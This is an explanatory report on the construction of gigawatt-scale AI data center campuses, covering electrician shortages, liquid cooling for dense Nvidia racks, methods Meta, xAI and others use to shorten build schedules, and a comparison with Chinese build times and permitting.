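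Electricians already commonly travel for work. Microsoft has described some who commute 75 miles or relocate temporarily, according to Fortune. Meta expected 5,000 construction jobs at its Hyperion campus, while the local IBEW branch had 500 members, nearly all of whom already had work if they wanted it (IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*). If 30–40% of the jobs are for electricians, the campus needs three to four times the branch's membership. Developers can house traveling crews in temporary camps or buy houses for them, as Musk is trying to do in Southaven. In Abilene, data center workers have added to the demand for homes, while jobs at the campus draw away the electricians needed to finish new ones.

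Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses. This can help a campus quickly by drawing electricians away from employers in those states.

Technology companies are paying for training. Meta planned to spend $115 million in 2026 on training electricians, welders, pipefitters and fiber technicians, and Google's charitable arm committed $50 million, according to 金融时报's *高薪抢工，美国数据中心建设告急* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article. Together the two sums are less than half a percent of the cost of one gigawatt campus. Meta runs its program with ABC. The IBEW aims to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade.

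Money for students may not be enough, because there are too few instructors. CSIS found that an electrician with data center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, but often only $50,000 to $70,000 as a teacher. Many recruits also leave early. In AGC's survey, 83% of firms had lost at least some new field workers within 90 days.

Immigration policy is currently reducing the supply of workers. About 29% of the firms in an AGC survey said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months. At 12% of firms, workers had left or stayed home because of actual or rumored raids, and 16% had subcontractors that lost workers. ABC, AGC and CSIS all want easier legal routes for foreign workers, but electricians who came this way would still need state licenses.

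Prefabrication also needs new factory capacity. Vertiv, a large maker of power and cooling equipment, takes more than 12 months to deliver its prefabricated systems, according to Bontigui and colleagues. If a developer discovers midway through fit-out that it has too few electricians, prefabricated systems ordered then would arrive too late to help, but it can still change how the crews work. Thomas Stemmerman of Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, told ENR that the owner had let the builders ignore the usual methods and plan the fastest installation they could.

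## Liquid cooling and denser racks

Air can't remove heat fast enough from racks that draw 100 kW or more, so builders have to pipe liquid to the chips. This gives pipefitters more work on an AI campus than at an older data center. The extra work falls in fit-out and commissioning, when there is little time left to recover from a delay.

### Power per rack

Few data centers have racks this dense. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey of operators, Bizo and Davis found that 69% reported less than 10 kW per rack, and only 13% had any racks of 50 kW or more.

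The table shows how quickly Nvidia's racks have moved away from that. The H100 figures come from an Nvidia design guide (2023), and the GB200 figures come from Nvidia's *Hardware* and the server maker Gigabyte's specification, *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. The GB300 power is calculated from an Nvidia engineer's slides, *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (Yang, 2025). The Vera Rubin rack's power comes from a newer Nvidia planning guide.

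| Nvidia rack | Chips | Power (kW) | Cooling | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one to four servers | 8 to 32 | 10 to 41 | Air | In use |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120 to 130 | About 80% liquid | In use |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | About 138 | 87% liquid | In use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Up to 227 | All liquid | Shipping |
| Kyber | 144 | Up to 600 as first announced | All liquid | Reportedly delayed to 2028 |

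Vera Rubin is the newest rack that customers can get. Microsoft's chief executive posted photos of one arriving in August 2026. The manufacturer Supermicro announced in September that it was shipping them, according to the Russian news article *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (ServerNews, 2026). A Vera Rubin rack has as many chips as a GB200 rack but can draw 75–90% more power.

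Kyber's specifications are less certain. Nvidia showed it in 2025 as a rack of up to 600 kW that would ship in the second half of 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*). The version on display in 2026 appeared to have half as many chips, and Lockwood couldn't tell whether its power had also halved. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028 because one circuit board was hard to make (The Next Web, *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, though the company insisted its roadmap was intact. The reported cause of the delay is unrelated to cooling, but a developer who designed a hall around Kyber for 2027 may have to open it with different racks.

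### How the heat gets outside

In direct-to-chip cooling, coolant picks up heat as it flows through channels inside a cold plate, a metal plate that sits on the chip. In a Vera Rubin rack, the coolant is three quarters water and one quarter propylene glycol, an antifreeze. It can enter at 45°C and leave at about 55°C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*.

Manifolds, which are pipes running up and down the rack, deliver coolant to each tray of chips and collect it afterwards. The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers heat from the coolant to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids, which keeps dirt in the building's pipes away from the cold plates. Some distribution units fit inside one rack, while others serve a whole row.

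The building loop carries the heat outdoors, where a dry cooler or a chiller removes it. A dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans, can't cool the water below the outside air temperature. A chiller can, but it uses much more electricity. Some sites pair chillers with cooling towers, which evaporate water to get rid of the heat.

A hall full of liquid-cooled racks still needs some air cooling. In a GB200 rack, fans cool the networking and storage parts. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, but Nvidia's design includes a separate, colder loop for air-cooled support equipment elsewhere in the hall. Builders therefore have to install and test two cooling systems.

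### How much water a rack needs

The flow depends on the heat, the heat capacity of water (4.18 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree) and how much the water warms up:

flow in kg per second = heat in kW / (4.18 × temperature rise in °C)

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat, so a Vera Rubin rack at full power gives off 227 kW. With Nvidia's 10-degree rise:

227 / (4.18 × 10) = 5.4 kg per second

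A kilogram of water is about a liter, so the rack needs about 326 liters (86 gallons) a minute. The glycol mixture holds slightly less heat than pure water, so the flow has to be roughly 5% higher. At the airflow in Nvidia's H100 guide, fans would have to move about 1,000 cubic meters of air a minute to cool the same rack, about 3,000 times the volume of water.

Yang's slides list a flow of about 1,000 liters a minute for eight GB300 racks that together draw 1.1 MW, with 87% of the heat going into the liquid. By the same formula, the coolant would warm by about 14 degrees, more than in the Vera Rubin example, so each kilowatt needs less flow.

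For a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power, all of it liquid-cooled:

1,000,000 / (4.18 × 10) = 23,900 kg per second

A gigawatt campus would need to circulate about 24,000 liters of water a second (380,000 gallons a minute), enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The water recirculates, so this flow determines the size of the pipes and pumps, not how much water the campus consumes. One 25 MW data hall, the size of those at Abilene, would need about 600 liters a second. At a typical speed of 2.5 meters a second, that takes a supply pipe about 55 cm across and another pipe for the return.

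### Extra work inside the hall

Cutting and welding leave particles in new pipes, and particles can block the narrow channels of a cold plate. Contractors have to flush and filter the pipes, then test them for leaks under pressure, before technicians connect expensive racks.

Liquid cooling also complicates commissioning. Ordinary load banks heat the air, so engineers also need ones that heat the coolant. Yang's slides show leak sensors in the trays and racks that exchange signals with the building's control system, which can shut off the coolant or the electricity. Someone has to test those signals and check the temperature, pressure and flow readings.

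In the illustrative 30-month schedule for a campus's first building, fit-out and commissioning are on the critical path. If piping adds a month to fit-out, and flushing and leak tests add a month to commissioning, the first workload moves to month 32. Those two months are an assumption, because manufacturers' documents give requirements but not how long a crew needs to meet them.

The racks are also getting heavier. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 metric tons, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, and a Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1.8. ServerNews adds that the newer rack is fragile and needs special handling and a building prepared for the load. The weight is a serious problem for older halls with raised floors. A new single-story building with a concrete slab should have much less trouble if the designers knew the rack weight before crews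 poured the slab.

### When the chips change during construction

Abilene took about 29 months from land clearing to the estimated opening of its last buildings. In roughly that time, Nvidia's racks went from 120 kW to 227 kW. A developer can easily finish a hall designed for a generation of chips that is no longer customers' first choice.

Changing racks doesn't necessarily require a new building. An Abilene hall has room for 500 racks and supports 25 MW of computing load, enough for about 190 GB200 racks at 130 kW each or 110 Vera Rubin racks at full power. Either way, the hall produces 25 MW of heat, so the outdoor cooling plant can stay about the same size.

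Cooling equipment sized for a row of GB200 racks is too small for a row of Vera Rubin racks. Gigabyte's in-rack distribution unit for the GB200 handles 200 kW, which is not enough for one Vera Rubin rack. Its larger unit, which serves a row, handles 1,350 kW. That is enough for about a dozen GB200 racks, counting only the heat that goes into the liquid, but only five Vera Rubin racks. Supermicro now offers a 1.8 MW unit, enough for seven. A developer who learns of the change in racks before fit-out can order different units with little delay, but one who has already installed the pipes may have to remove some of them.

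Kyber would also require a different electrical layout. GB200 racks distribute power internally at 54 volts, and Nvidia says this starts to reach physical limits above 200 kW because the copper bars and power equipment take up too much space. The company plans to supply Kyber with 800-volt direct current. Lockwood describes a cabinet of power equipment that would stand beside each rack.

### Meta's redesign of 2022

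The clearest example of a redesign stopping construction predates the first gigawatt campuses. In December 2022, Meta halted two data centers in Odense, Denmark, after work had begun, and canceled a $342 million contract signed four months earlier (Bloomberg's *Meta Stops Planned $342 Million Data Center Expansion in Denmark* (2022)). A Meta spokesman, Peter Münster, said AI needed a different type of data center and the site didn't fit the company's needs, according to DCD's *After Meta cancels Odense data center expansion, other projects are being rescoped*. The new facilities would be liquid-cooled.

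Meta then paused a 900,000-square-foot data center in Temple, Texas, where work had started that spring. The company called the pause temporary and said it was changing the design (DCD's *Meta pauses construction of Temple, Texas data center*). It was reworking 11 projects in all, and the new designs weren't finished (TechRadar's *Meta just halted a major data centre project to focus on AI*). Crews would complete the buildings already under construction, but later phases on the same campuses might have to wait (Data Center Frontier's *Meta Rethinks its Data Center Design for an AI-Powered Future*).

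Cooling was probably only part of the reason. Meta's market value had fallen by more than half that year, which gave it a separate motive to cut spending. It was also moving from buildings for ordinary online services to buildings for AI, a bigger change than replacing one liquid-cooled rack with another. Whatever the cause, Meta entered 2023 with unfinished sites and no final design for them.

The first GB200 racks overheated and leaked, according to press reports in 2024 and 2025, and suppliers had to fix these faults before they could deliver racks in large numbers. Such faults delay a campus only if its halls are finished before the racks arrive.

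### Warmer coolant and fewer chillers

Chillers can be hard to get, and xAI rented mobile cooling units in Memphis to avoid the wait. A campus that runs its coolant warmer can buy fewer chillers.

For example, if the distribution unit's heat exchanger needs a 4°C difference between the two loops, as in Gigabyte's specification, and the dry cooler needs a 6°C difference between the water and the air, then supplying coolant at 45°C requires building water at 41°C. The dry cooler can provide that alone until the outside air reaches 35°C (95°F). With coolant at 40°C, the temperature on Yang's GB300 slides, the limit is 30°C.

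Summer afternoons in Texas are often hotter than 35°C, so a campus there still needs some chillers, but not a full set. With the air at 38°C, the dry cooler would bring the water down to 44°C and the chillers would remove only the last 3 degrees. If the water in the building loop warms by 10 degrees, the chillers would remove 30% of the heat.

In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article that promotes liquid cooling, an Nvidia director expects chillers to run for maybe 1% of the year in some climates. But Nvidia's planning guide says a site in Arizona may need extra cooling for much of the year, and chillers in the hottest weather. Running a chiller for only a few days a year saves a lot of electricity, but the developer still has to buy it, wait for delivery and test it.

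### Standard racks and room to grow

Keeping the same rack format from one generation to the next also helps. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the Vera Rubin rack as the second generation of the design Nvidia introduced with the GB200. Builders can therefore keep much of a hall's layout even if they have to change the pipes and power supply. Nvidia plans to publish the upgraded rack as an open standard, and says changes to the trays make assembly simpler.

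Some suppliers sell larger units of the same design. In Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the basic unit has 1,152 chips in 16 racks and needs 5 MW, so a gigawatt would take 200 of them. Crews repeat the same pipe connections and tests for each unit. Factories can test the coolant distribution units before delivery, but engineers can test the whole loop only after crews have connected it on site.

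Nvidia recommends that developers provide space, power, cooling and network connections for the largest number of chips they plan to install, but at first install only the racks the first workload requires. It advises sizing the cooling beside each rack for the highest power setting and the building's water loop for a lower one, because software can keep the racks from all reaching peak power at once.

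Nvidia benefits when customers leave room for more of its chips, but its advice to do so makes sense for pipes, because replacing a pipe above a row of working racks is much harder than installing a wider one at the start. The advice is harder to follow for racks that don't exist yet. Anyone who prepared a hall for 600 kW racks in 2025 would have spent money on a design that Nvidia has since changed.

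### Outside air and closed water loops

Amazon avoided much of the work of installing liquid cooling at New Carlisle, where it uses its own Trainium2 chips and cools them with outside air. The campus took as long to open as the liquid-cooled one at Abilene and started with far more IT power, but the two sites differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the cooling.

Air cooling doesn't remove every delay, either. Epoch AI added four months to its opening date for New Carlisle's last two buildings, partly because of unfinished cooling units. Nobody outside the project knows how much of that time the cooling equipment took.

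Epoch AI found that at least six of the seven US Stargate sites had chosen closed loops, which recirculate their water instead of evaporating it, partly to answer public concern about water use. Conventional cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons a year per megawatt, according to Nvidia, or about 2.6 billion gallons for a gigawatt. A campus that needs almost none of this water has less to negotiate with the water utility and gives opponents one fewer objection.

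Epoch AI thinks closed cooling loops probably save the projects time but make them more expensive. The loops also tend to use more electricity than evaporative cooling in hot weather, so they can be a poor choice for a campus that has plenty of water but not enough power.

### Whether cooling has set an opening date

The best evidence of cooling delays comes from sites smaller than a gigawatt, such as DataOne's delayed campus in New Jersey and the Core Scientific buildings in Texas that had no chillers two months before their deadline.

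Lack of power, rather than cooling, seems to have delayed the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI saw in satellite images that most of the chillers the cluster needed were in place about six weeks before the turbines looked ready.

Since then, cooling and power there have been more evenly matched. Epoch AI calculated that in June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. The cooling estimates are much too uncertain for that difference to show which one was the limit. In August, Epoch AI projected that the finished campus would have permanent cooling for about 1,390 MW but power for 1,500 MW, so xAI would need mobile coolers to use all the power.

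Satellite evidence is also badly suited to this question. Epoch AI often uses visible cooling equipment to estimate how many computers are running, so computers waiting for chillers would look the same as computers that hadn't arrived. Flushing and leak tests happen indoors, so they don't appear in the images.

The longer waits at other large campuses have had other causes. Some of Meta's tents at Prometheus were waiting for gas power plants, and the Stargate campus in New Mexico depends on a pipeline. Cooling isn't known to have caused Microsoft's pause and redesign at Mount Pleasant. It hasn't clearly set the opening date of any gigawatt campus, although it could have added weeks to many of them without outsiders noticing.

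So far, there is better evidence for what cooling costs than for how much delay it causes. Morgan Stanley estimated that the cooling parts in one GB300 rack cost $49,860, rising to $55,710 in the Rubin generation (Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack*). A gigawatt of IT power could supply at most 4,400 Vera Rubin racks at full power. Their cooling parts would cost about $245 million, or 0.6% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a campus of that size. The $245 million excludes the pipes and the outdoor plant.

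The electricity that cooling uses probably matters more. On a campus with 1,000 MW of facility power, a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.4 instead of 1.2 leaves 119 MW less for computers, more than one building at Abilene.

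## Methods of shortening the schedule

Developers have about ten ways to open a campus sooner. Most of these methods speed up work on the buildings, which helps only if the buildings are on the critical path.

| Method | What it shortens | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a building | Clearing, foundations, shell | Colossus 1: 100,000 chips in 122 days, by xAI's count | Few suitable buildings |
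| Tents | Foundations, shell | Prometheus: five tents up in about five months | Higher operating risk |
| Prefabricated power and cooling | Fit-out, commissioning | Prometheus tents, with unclear savings | Early orders, fixed designs |
| One repeated design | Fit-out | Abilene: eight halls in under 18 months | A mistake affects every building |
| Building before the design is complete | Design | Abilene: groundbreaking ten weeks after the first design meeting | Rework |
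| Ordering equipment before choosing a site | Waiting for deliveries | Crusoe: 29 turbines ordered by June 2025, some perhaps for other sites | Deposits, equipment that may not fit |
| Round-the-clock shifts | All work on site | Colossus 1 | Overtime pay, tired crews |
| Opening building by building | Wait for the last building | Abilene: first building 13 months before the last | Construction beside running computers |
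| Temporary on-site power | Wait for the grid | Colossus 2: first cluster in eight months | Emissions, fuel, lawsuits |
| Less backup equipment | Fit-out, commissioning, air permits | Prometheus tents | Power failures stop the computers |

Many of the published claims about time savings come from companies that sell the methods. For example, one of Abilene's builders wrote the article about the overlapping work there. Dated permits and satellite images are better evidence, and both are available for Meta's projects in Ohio.

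### Reusing buildings and substations

In 2023, Meta emptied five working data centers to make room for 129,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that the conversion took months. The buildings already had power and network connections, which xAI's empty factory in Memphis mostly lacked. But Meta lost the computing capacity those buildings had been providing, so only a company with plenty of other data centers could do the same.

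A developer can use a substation built for another customer, too. The utility AEP Ohio built one near New Albany for an Intel chip factory, but Intel delayed the project as the substation neared completion in 2025. Meta arranged to draw up to 250 MW from it until the end of 2028, over four temporary lines that Meta pays to install and later remove. AEP had applied in 2023 to build the substation, so Meta avoided a wait of about two years. It isn't clear which of Meta's buildings get this power.

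### Meta's tents at Prometheus

In 2025, Meta started adding tents to Prometheus, its AI campus spread across a business park in New Albany. The tents are long buildings of waterproof fabric over an aluminum frame. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to avoid spending four years on concrete buildings, according to Fast Company. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network that joins the buildings into one cluster. This network lets the company add whatever kind of building opens soonest.

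City permits show that Meta's first five buildings in New Albany took two to three years, according to Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The permits also show that work on five tents of about 125,000 square feet each started between April and June 2025. Meta expected to finish them within a year.

Satellite images showed all five of Meta's tents standing by about September 2025. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* later gave the start of construction as April to June 2026, apparently by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* repeated the wrong year and a build time of three months.

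The table below combines the permit dates with Epoch AI's log and Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, a page on the gas plants that power the tents.

| Date | Tents | Gas plants |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Work starts on five tents | Ohio approves the south plant, and construction starts |
| September 2025 | All five are standing | Construction starts on the north plant |
| January 2026 | Power or cooling equipment still incomplete | 7 turbines in place at the south plant |
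| May 2026 | Structures look complete, work continues around them | 11 turbines look complete at the south plant |
| August 31, 2026 | Four of the six southern tents running | South plant at about 69% of capacity |
| November 30, 2026 | 12 tents running (estimated) | Both plants complete (estimated) |
| July 2028 | 18 tents running (projected) | Third plant complete (projected) |

SynMax dates land clearing for Meta's tents to April 27, 2025, which fits the New Albany permits. The first AI tents started running between the mid-May images and the end of August 2026, so they took 13 to 16 months, longer than Meta had planned. That is still 8 to 23 months less than its earlier buildings took, and the saving may be larger if the permits for those buildings cover only construction. But New Carlisle and Abilene, which have ordinary buildings, also opened after 16 months.

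SynMax calls a tent project the fastest in its 2025 data but doesn't give the project's opening date. The ranking may refer to the first tent, which Epoch AI doesn't count as part of the AI cluster.

The four tents running at Prometheus in August had about 103 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. That was 22% of the IT power running at the site. Each tent had about 26 MW, roughly the same as one data hall at Abilene. The four tents cost about $3.9 billion, including chips with the computing power of about 117,000 H100s.

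*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the cluster includes tents and that its first phase trained Meta's Muse models. It doesn't say how much of that training took place in tents.

### Gas plants and missing generators

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, SemiAnalysis, July 2025) describes the original power plan for Meta's tents. They would use Meta's existing substations and have no diesel generators, and Meta might have to stop some work on the hottest days. But the local grid couldn't keep up with Meta's plans, and AEP Ohio had paused new data center connections, so Meta signed a ten-year contract with the pipeline company Williams for two gas plants of 200 MW each.

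The south plant reached partial operation about 15 months after construction started. It costs about $1.6 billion, or $8 million per megawatt. If the north plant costs the same, the pair will cost $3.2 billion, about 8% of Epoch AI's projected cost for Prometheus. Each plant has 30 generating units. The south plant's units include spares, which partly make up for the lack of diesel generators.

The south plant could emit greenhouse gases equivalent to about 1.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. It could also emit 239 tons of nitrogen oxides, just under the 250-ton threshold for a major construction permit. Williams's subsidiary is legally responsible for the emissions, so Meta doesn't include them in the direct emissions it reports for New Albany.

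Leaving out diesel generators reduces the equipment to buy, install and test, and avoids the need for an air permit for them, but it gives the tents less protection against a power failure. Meta's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) acknowledges that building faster means accepting lower reliability than the company is used to. An excavator had recently damaged a power pole, and Meta had to cut power to an entire data center.

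AI training can tolerate some interruptions. Lee and colleagues report about one interruption per 47,000 hours of chip time, yet more than 85% of the computing time in the main training runs went to useful work. At that interruption rate, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. A power cut could last much longer than an ordinary fault, but a company can restart a training run from saved progress. Chatbot users would notice the outage immediately unless another site took over.

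### Prefabricated equipment and repeated designs

Prefabrication lets factory workers assemble and test power and cooling units while other crews prepare the site. Meta's tents use such units, but satellite images don't clearly show that this saved time. Equipment was still incomplete in January 2026, about four months after the tents were up. In the illustrative schedule, the whole fit-out takes six months. Meta may have had little reason to hurry, since the gas plant wasn't ready.

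The buyer also has to settle the design early because delivery can take more than a year, and the racks may change in the meantime.

Repeating one design lets crews get faster and lets a developer order the same parts in bulk, but it also repeats any faults in the design. At Abilene, crews moved straight from one data hall to the next, so the benefit of repetition is hard to separate from the benefit of working on several halls at once.

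Meta's redesign after its 2022 pause shows why claimed savings need checking. In 2023 the company said its new buildings would cost 31% less and take half as long, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). That would mean 12 to 18 months if a building normally takes two to three years. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings at one Meta campus with ordinary buildings opened about 28 months after the company started clearing the site in March 2024. That campus may not use the new design, and Meta's claim may have covered construction alone. But in 2025 Zuckerberg was still complaining about buildings that took four years to build.

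### Early starts, night shifts and partial openings

Starting construction before the design is complete, as at Abilene, moves up the whole schedule, but design changes get more expensive once crews have poured concrete. Meta's canceled expansion in Denmark is an extreme case of such a change.

Equipment orders may have to come even earlier than construction. To meet the illustrative schedule, a developer has to order a transformer with a 24-month lead time by month 1, three months before securing the land. If the site falls through, a company with several projects can use the transformer elsewhere, provided the voltage and size are right.

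Night shifts add little to the cost of a campus. If electricians' wages total $140 million and every hour is paid at a 25% premium, the extra cost is $35 million, less than 0.1% of a $38 billion campus. The harder problems are finding the extra crews and keeping tired workers safe around heavy equipment.

Opening a campus one building at a time makes part of it usable early, but doesn't make any building finish sooner. At Abilene, it let OpenAI use the first building 13 months before the estimated opening of the last. Over that period, the finished buildings provided about as much computing capacity as the whole campus would in four and a half months. The main risk is that crews working nearby will damage live power lines.

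### The sample schedule recalculated

The table below adds six methods, one after another, to the illustrative 30-month schedule for a campus's first building. The durations are again round numbers. The last column gives the saving when a developer uses only the method in that row.

| Method added | Assumed change (months) | Building ready (month) | Power ready (month) | First workload (month) | Saving alone (months) |
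|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 | 22 | 30 | – |
| Tent | Foundations 3 to 2, shell 4 to 2 | 22 | 22 | 27 | 3 |
| Prefabricated units | Fit-out 6 to 4 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 2 |
| Extra shifts | Clearing 2 to 1, fit-out 4 to 3 | 18 | 22 | 27 | 2 |
| Rented generators | Power 6 months after permits | 18 | 16 | 23 | 0 |
| No backup generators | Commissioning 3 to 2 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 1 |
| Starting with half the racks | Racks 2 to 1 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 1 |

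The tent saves three months, so the building and the substation are ready at the same time. Prefabricated units and extra shifts finish the building another four months sooner, but the first workload doesn't start any earlier because it has to wait for the substation.

Rented generators save four months, but only if construction of the building is also sped up, because otherwise the building takes longer than the power supply. Shortening commissioning or rack installation always saves time, because both steps come after the building and the power supply are ready.

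If the developer uses all the other methods but takes 15 months to build a gas plant, about as long as Meta's south plant took to start running, power is ready at month 25. The first workload then runs at month 28, only two months earlier than in the original schedule.

Land and permits take 10 of the 21 months in the fastest schedule, compared with 10 of 30 in the original. A slow rezoning would delay the opening by the same amount in both schedules.

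### Method, money or site

Meta's projects are useful to compare because the same company pays for all of them. The dates in the table are from Epoch AI, except for the start of the southern tents.

| Meta project | Start of work | First AI computing | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, southern tents | April 2025 | May to August 2026 | 13 to 16 |
| Prometheus, first six northern tents | June 2025 | November 2026 (estimated) | 18 |
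| Prometheus, next six northern tents | By March 2026 | July 2028 (projected) | About 28 |
| Campus with ordinary buildings | March 2024 | June 2026 (estimated) | 28 |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 (projected) | 36 |

SynMax concluded that the construction method affects build time more than the company does. Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry as a whole, even though one of them was the fastest in SynMax's data, so money alone doesn't explain the differences.

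The tents only partly support that conclusion. All three groups are built the same way in the same business park, but the last is due to take about twice as long as the first because its gas plant won't be ready until 2028, a date Epoch AI calls conservative. Tents let Meta put a roof over its equipment quickly, but the power supply seems to explain most of the difference in opening dates.

Meta could also put up the tents without first finding land in an unfamiliar town. It has been in New Albany since 2017 and has a 740-acre tract there, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. Easier rules for temporary structures probably didn't speed up the work, since the Ohio Board of Building Standards treats a tent as temporary only if the owner intends to keep it up for less than 180 days.

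Richer companies still have an advantage when a site has no power, since few could pay $1.6 billion for a 200 MW plant. According to Epoch AI, at least three of the seven US Stargate sites also use on-site gas to avoid waiting for the grid. Epoch expects this to save time but cost more.

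## Build speed and permitting in other countries

A government that controls the land, the grid and the permits could in principle spare a developer most of the delays that US campuses face. In late November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a US data center takes "probably about three years" from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend", as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

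Both halves of Huang's comparison are exaggerated. The first buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene opened 16 months after land clearing, and three years is close only for slower sites such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin. The hospital is presumably one of the emergency hospitals that crews in Wuhan assembled from prefabricated rooms in early 2020. That took about ten days, and a hospital needs a tiny fraction of the power of an AI campus. Huang also stands to gain if Nvidia's American customers get permits faster.

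### Dated builds in China

The claim can be tested at a few Chinese sites using satellite images. The table combines Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which cover two sites in Inner Mongolia. Huawei owns the chips at the first, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may use the second.

| Site and start of land clearing | Date | Months since clearing | IT power running (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
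| Horinger, Oct 2023 | Jun 2025 | 20 | 42 |
| | May 2026 | 31 | 87 |
| | Aug 2026 | 34 | 170 |
| Ulanqab, Mar 2024 | Jul 2025 | 15 | 38 |
| | Nov 2025 | 19 | 171 |
| | Dec 2025 | 20 | 221 |
| | Sep 2027 (projected) | 41 | 700 |

Horinger was slower than the fastest American campuses at every stage. It took four months longer than Abilene to go from land clearing to opening, opened with less than half the power, and then added only 9 MW a month. Ulanqab kept pace with Abilene, which had 206 MW running after 19 months. Ulanqab's first five buildings took about a year each, but the next four are on track to take about two years each.

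The Ulanqab dates may also be too early. Epoch AI assumes that each building there started running three months after its structure was finished. It used the same assumption at Horinger until recently. A copy of its data from early September, republished by Globaia (2026), lists Horinger's fourth building as opening in July 2025 and its second in February 2026. Epoch AI now dates both openings ten months later, in May and December 2026, and has lowered its estimate of the site's current capacity from 242 to 170 MW.

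Wuhu, a city on the Yangtze in eastern China, offers two more dates. Epoch AI estimates that one Huawei building there took 550 days, or 18 months, to become fully operational. A separate computing center in the city is a much slower case. According to World Construction Network, its developer announced it in the third quarter of 2022, started work in the fourth quarter of 2023 and should finish by early 2027. That is at least three years of construction, after a wait of 12 to 18 months. (The project has four data centers, so the first may open well before the end.)

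Upgrading existing buildings doesn't look especially fast either. At Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, near Beijing, crews started fitting new chillers to three buildings in July 2024, and the first image showing them ready is from September 2025. The upgrade supplied 85 MW. By comparison, xAI installed its first 139 MW in an empty factory in Memphis in just over four months.

### Construction, chips or demand

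None of this proves that Chinese builders are slow, because they may have had no reason to hurry. Horinger's fourth building was complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but it didn't open for another 15 months. Cooling towers are ordinary industrial equipment, and Huawei could surely have got them sooner if it needed them.

The most likely reason is a shortage of advanced chips. Huawei depends on high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable supply as Huawei in 2026. Chinese builders can evidently complete much larger sites than Horinger. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. That site could be the best evidence for Huang's claim, but only if its start date can be reliably established.

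Racks in the Horinger area are reportedly about 76% full, and the empty ones could reflect either a shortage of chips or weak demand. The Chinese state also has reasons to build ahead of demand. Its policy documents linked computing power to national power even before ChatGPT, according to a researcher quoted in The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026).

Of the three explanations, a lack of construction skill fits these sites least well, since the company whose work slowed at Ulanqab had built faster on the same land a year earlier. But if chips are the limit, these dates don't show how fast China could build a gigawatt campus with enough chips to fill it.

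### How China approves a data center

China has no private ownership of land. The state owns urban land, and village collectives own most rural land, which local governments can take for development if they pay compensation. Developers get the right to use a plot, usually for up to 50 years for industry. The local government that grants this right also decides what may be built there and often wants the investment, so a developer is unlikely to acquire a plot and then lose a rezoning vote.

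At Ulanqab, land clearing began around the time VNET announced its agreement with the city government. In Wuhu, officials turned over 760 acres of former rice fields to data centers for Huawei and three state telecom companies, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. Chinese farmers who object to losing their land have far fewer ways to stop a project than residents of Saline Township had.

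China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program, launched in 2021, steers data centers toward areas chosen in advance, including Horinger, Wuhu and the district around Zhangbei. State-owned grid companies can then plan lines and substations for a whole cluster instead of waiting for each developer to apply. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* attributes the choice of Zhangbei County to its abundant wind and solar power.

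Large projects still have to pass an energy review, usually by the provincial government, before construction starts, and local officials who need to meet energy targets can refuse approval. In the program's hubs, new data centers have to meet strict efficiency limits and get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources.

Chinese officials may take about as long to approve a project as officials at a good American site. In 2019, China's central government set a nationwide target of 120 working days for approving a construction project, down from an average of more than 200. The target is nearly six months, about as long as permitting takes in the illustrative 30-month schedule for a campus's first building. Some Chinese cities issue the construction permit on the day the developer gets the land, but they do so by reviewing the design beforehand.

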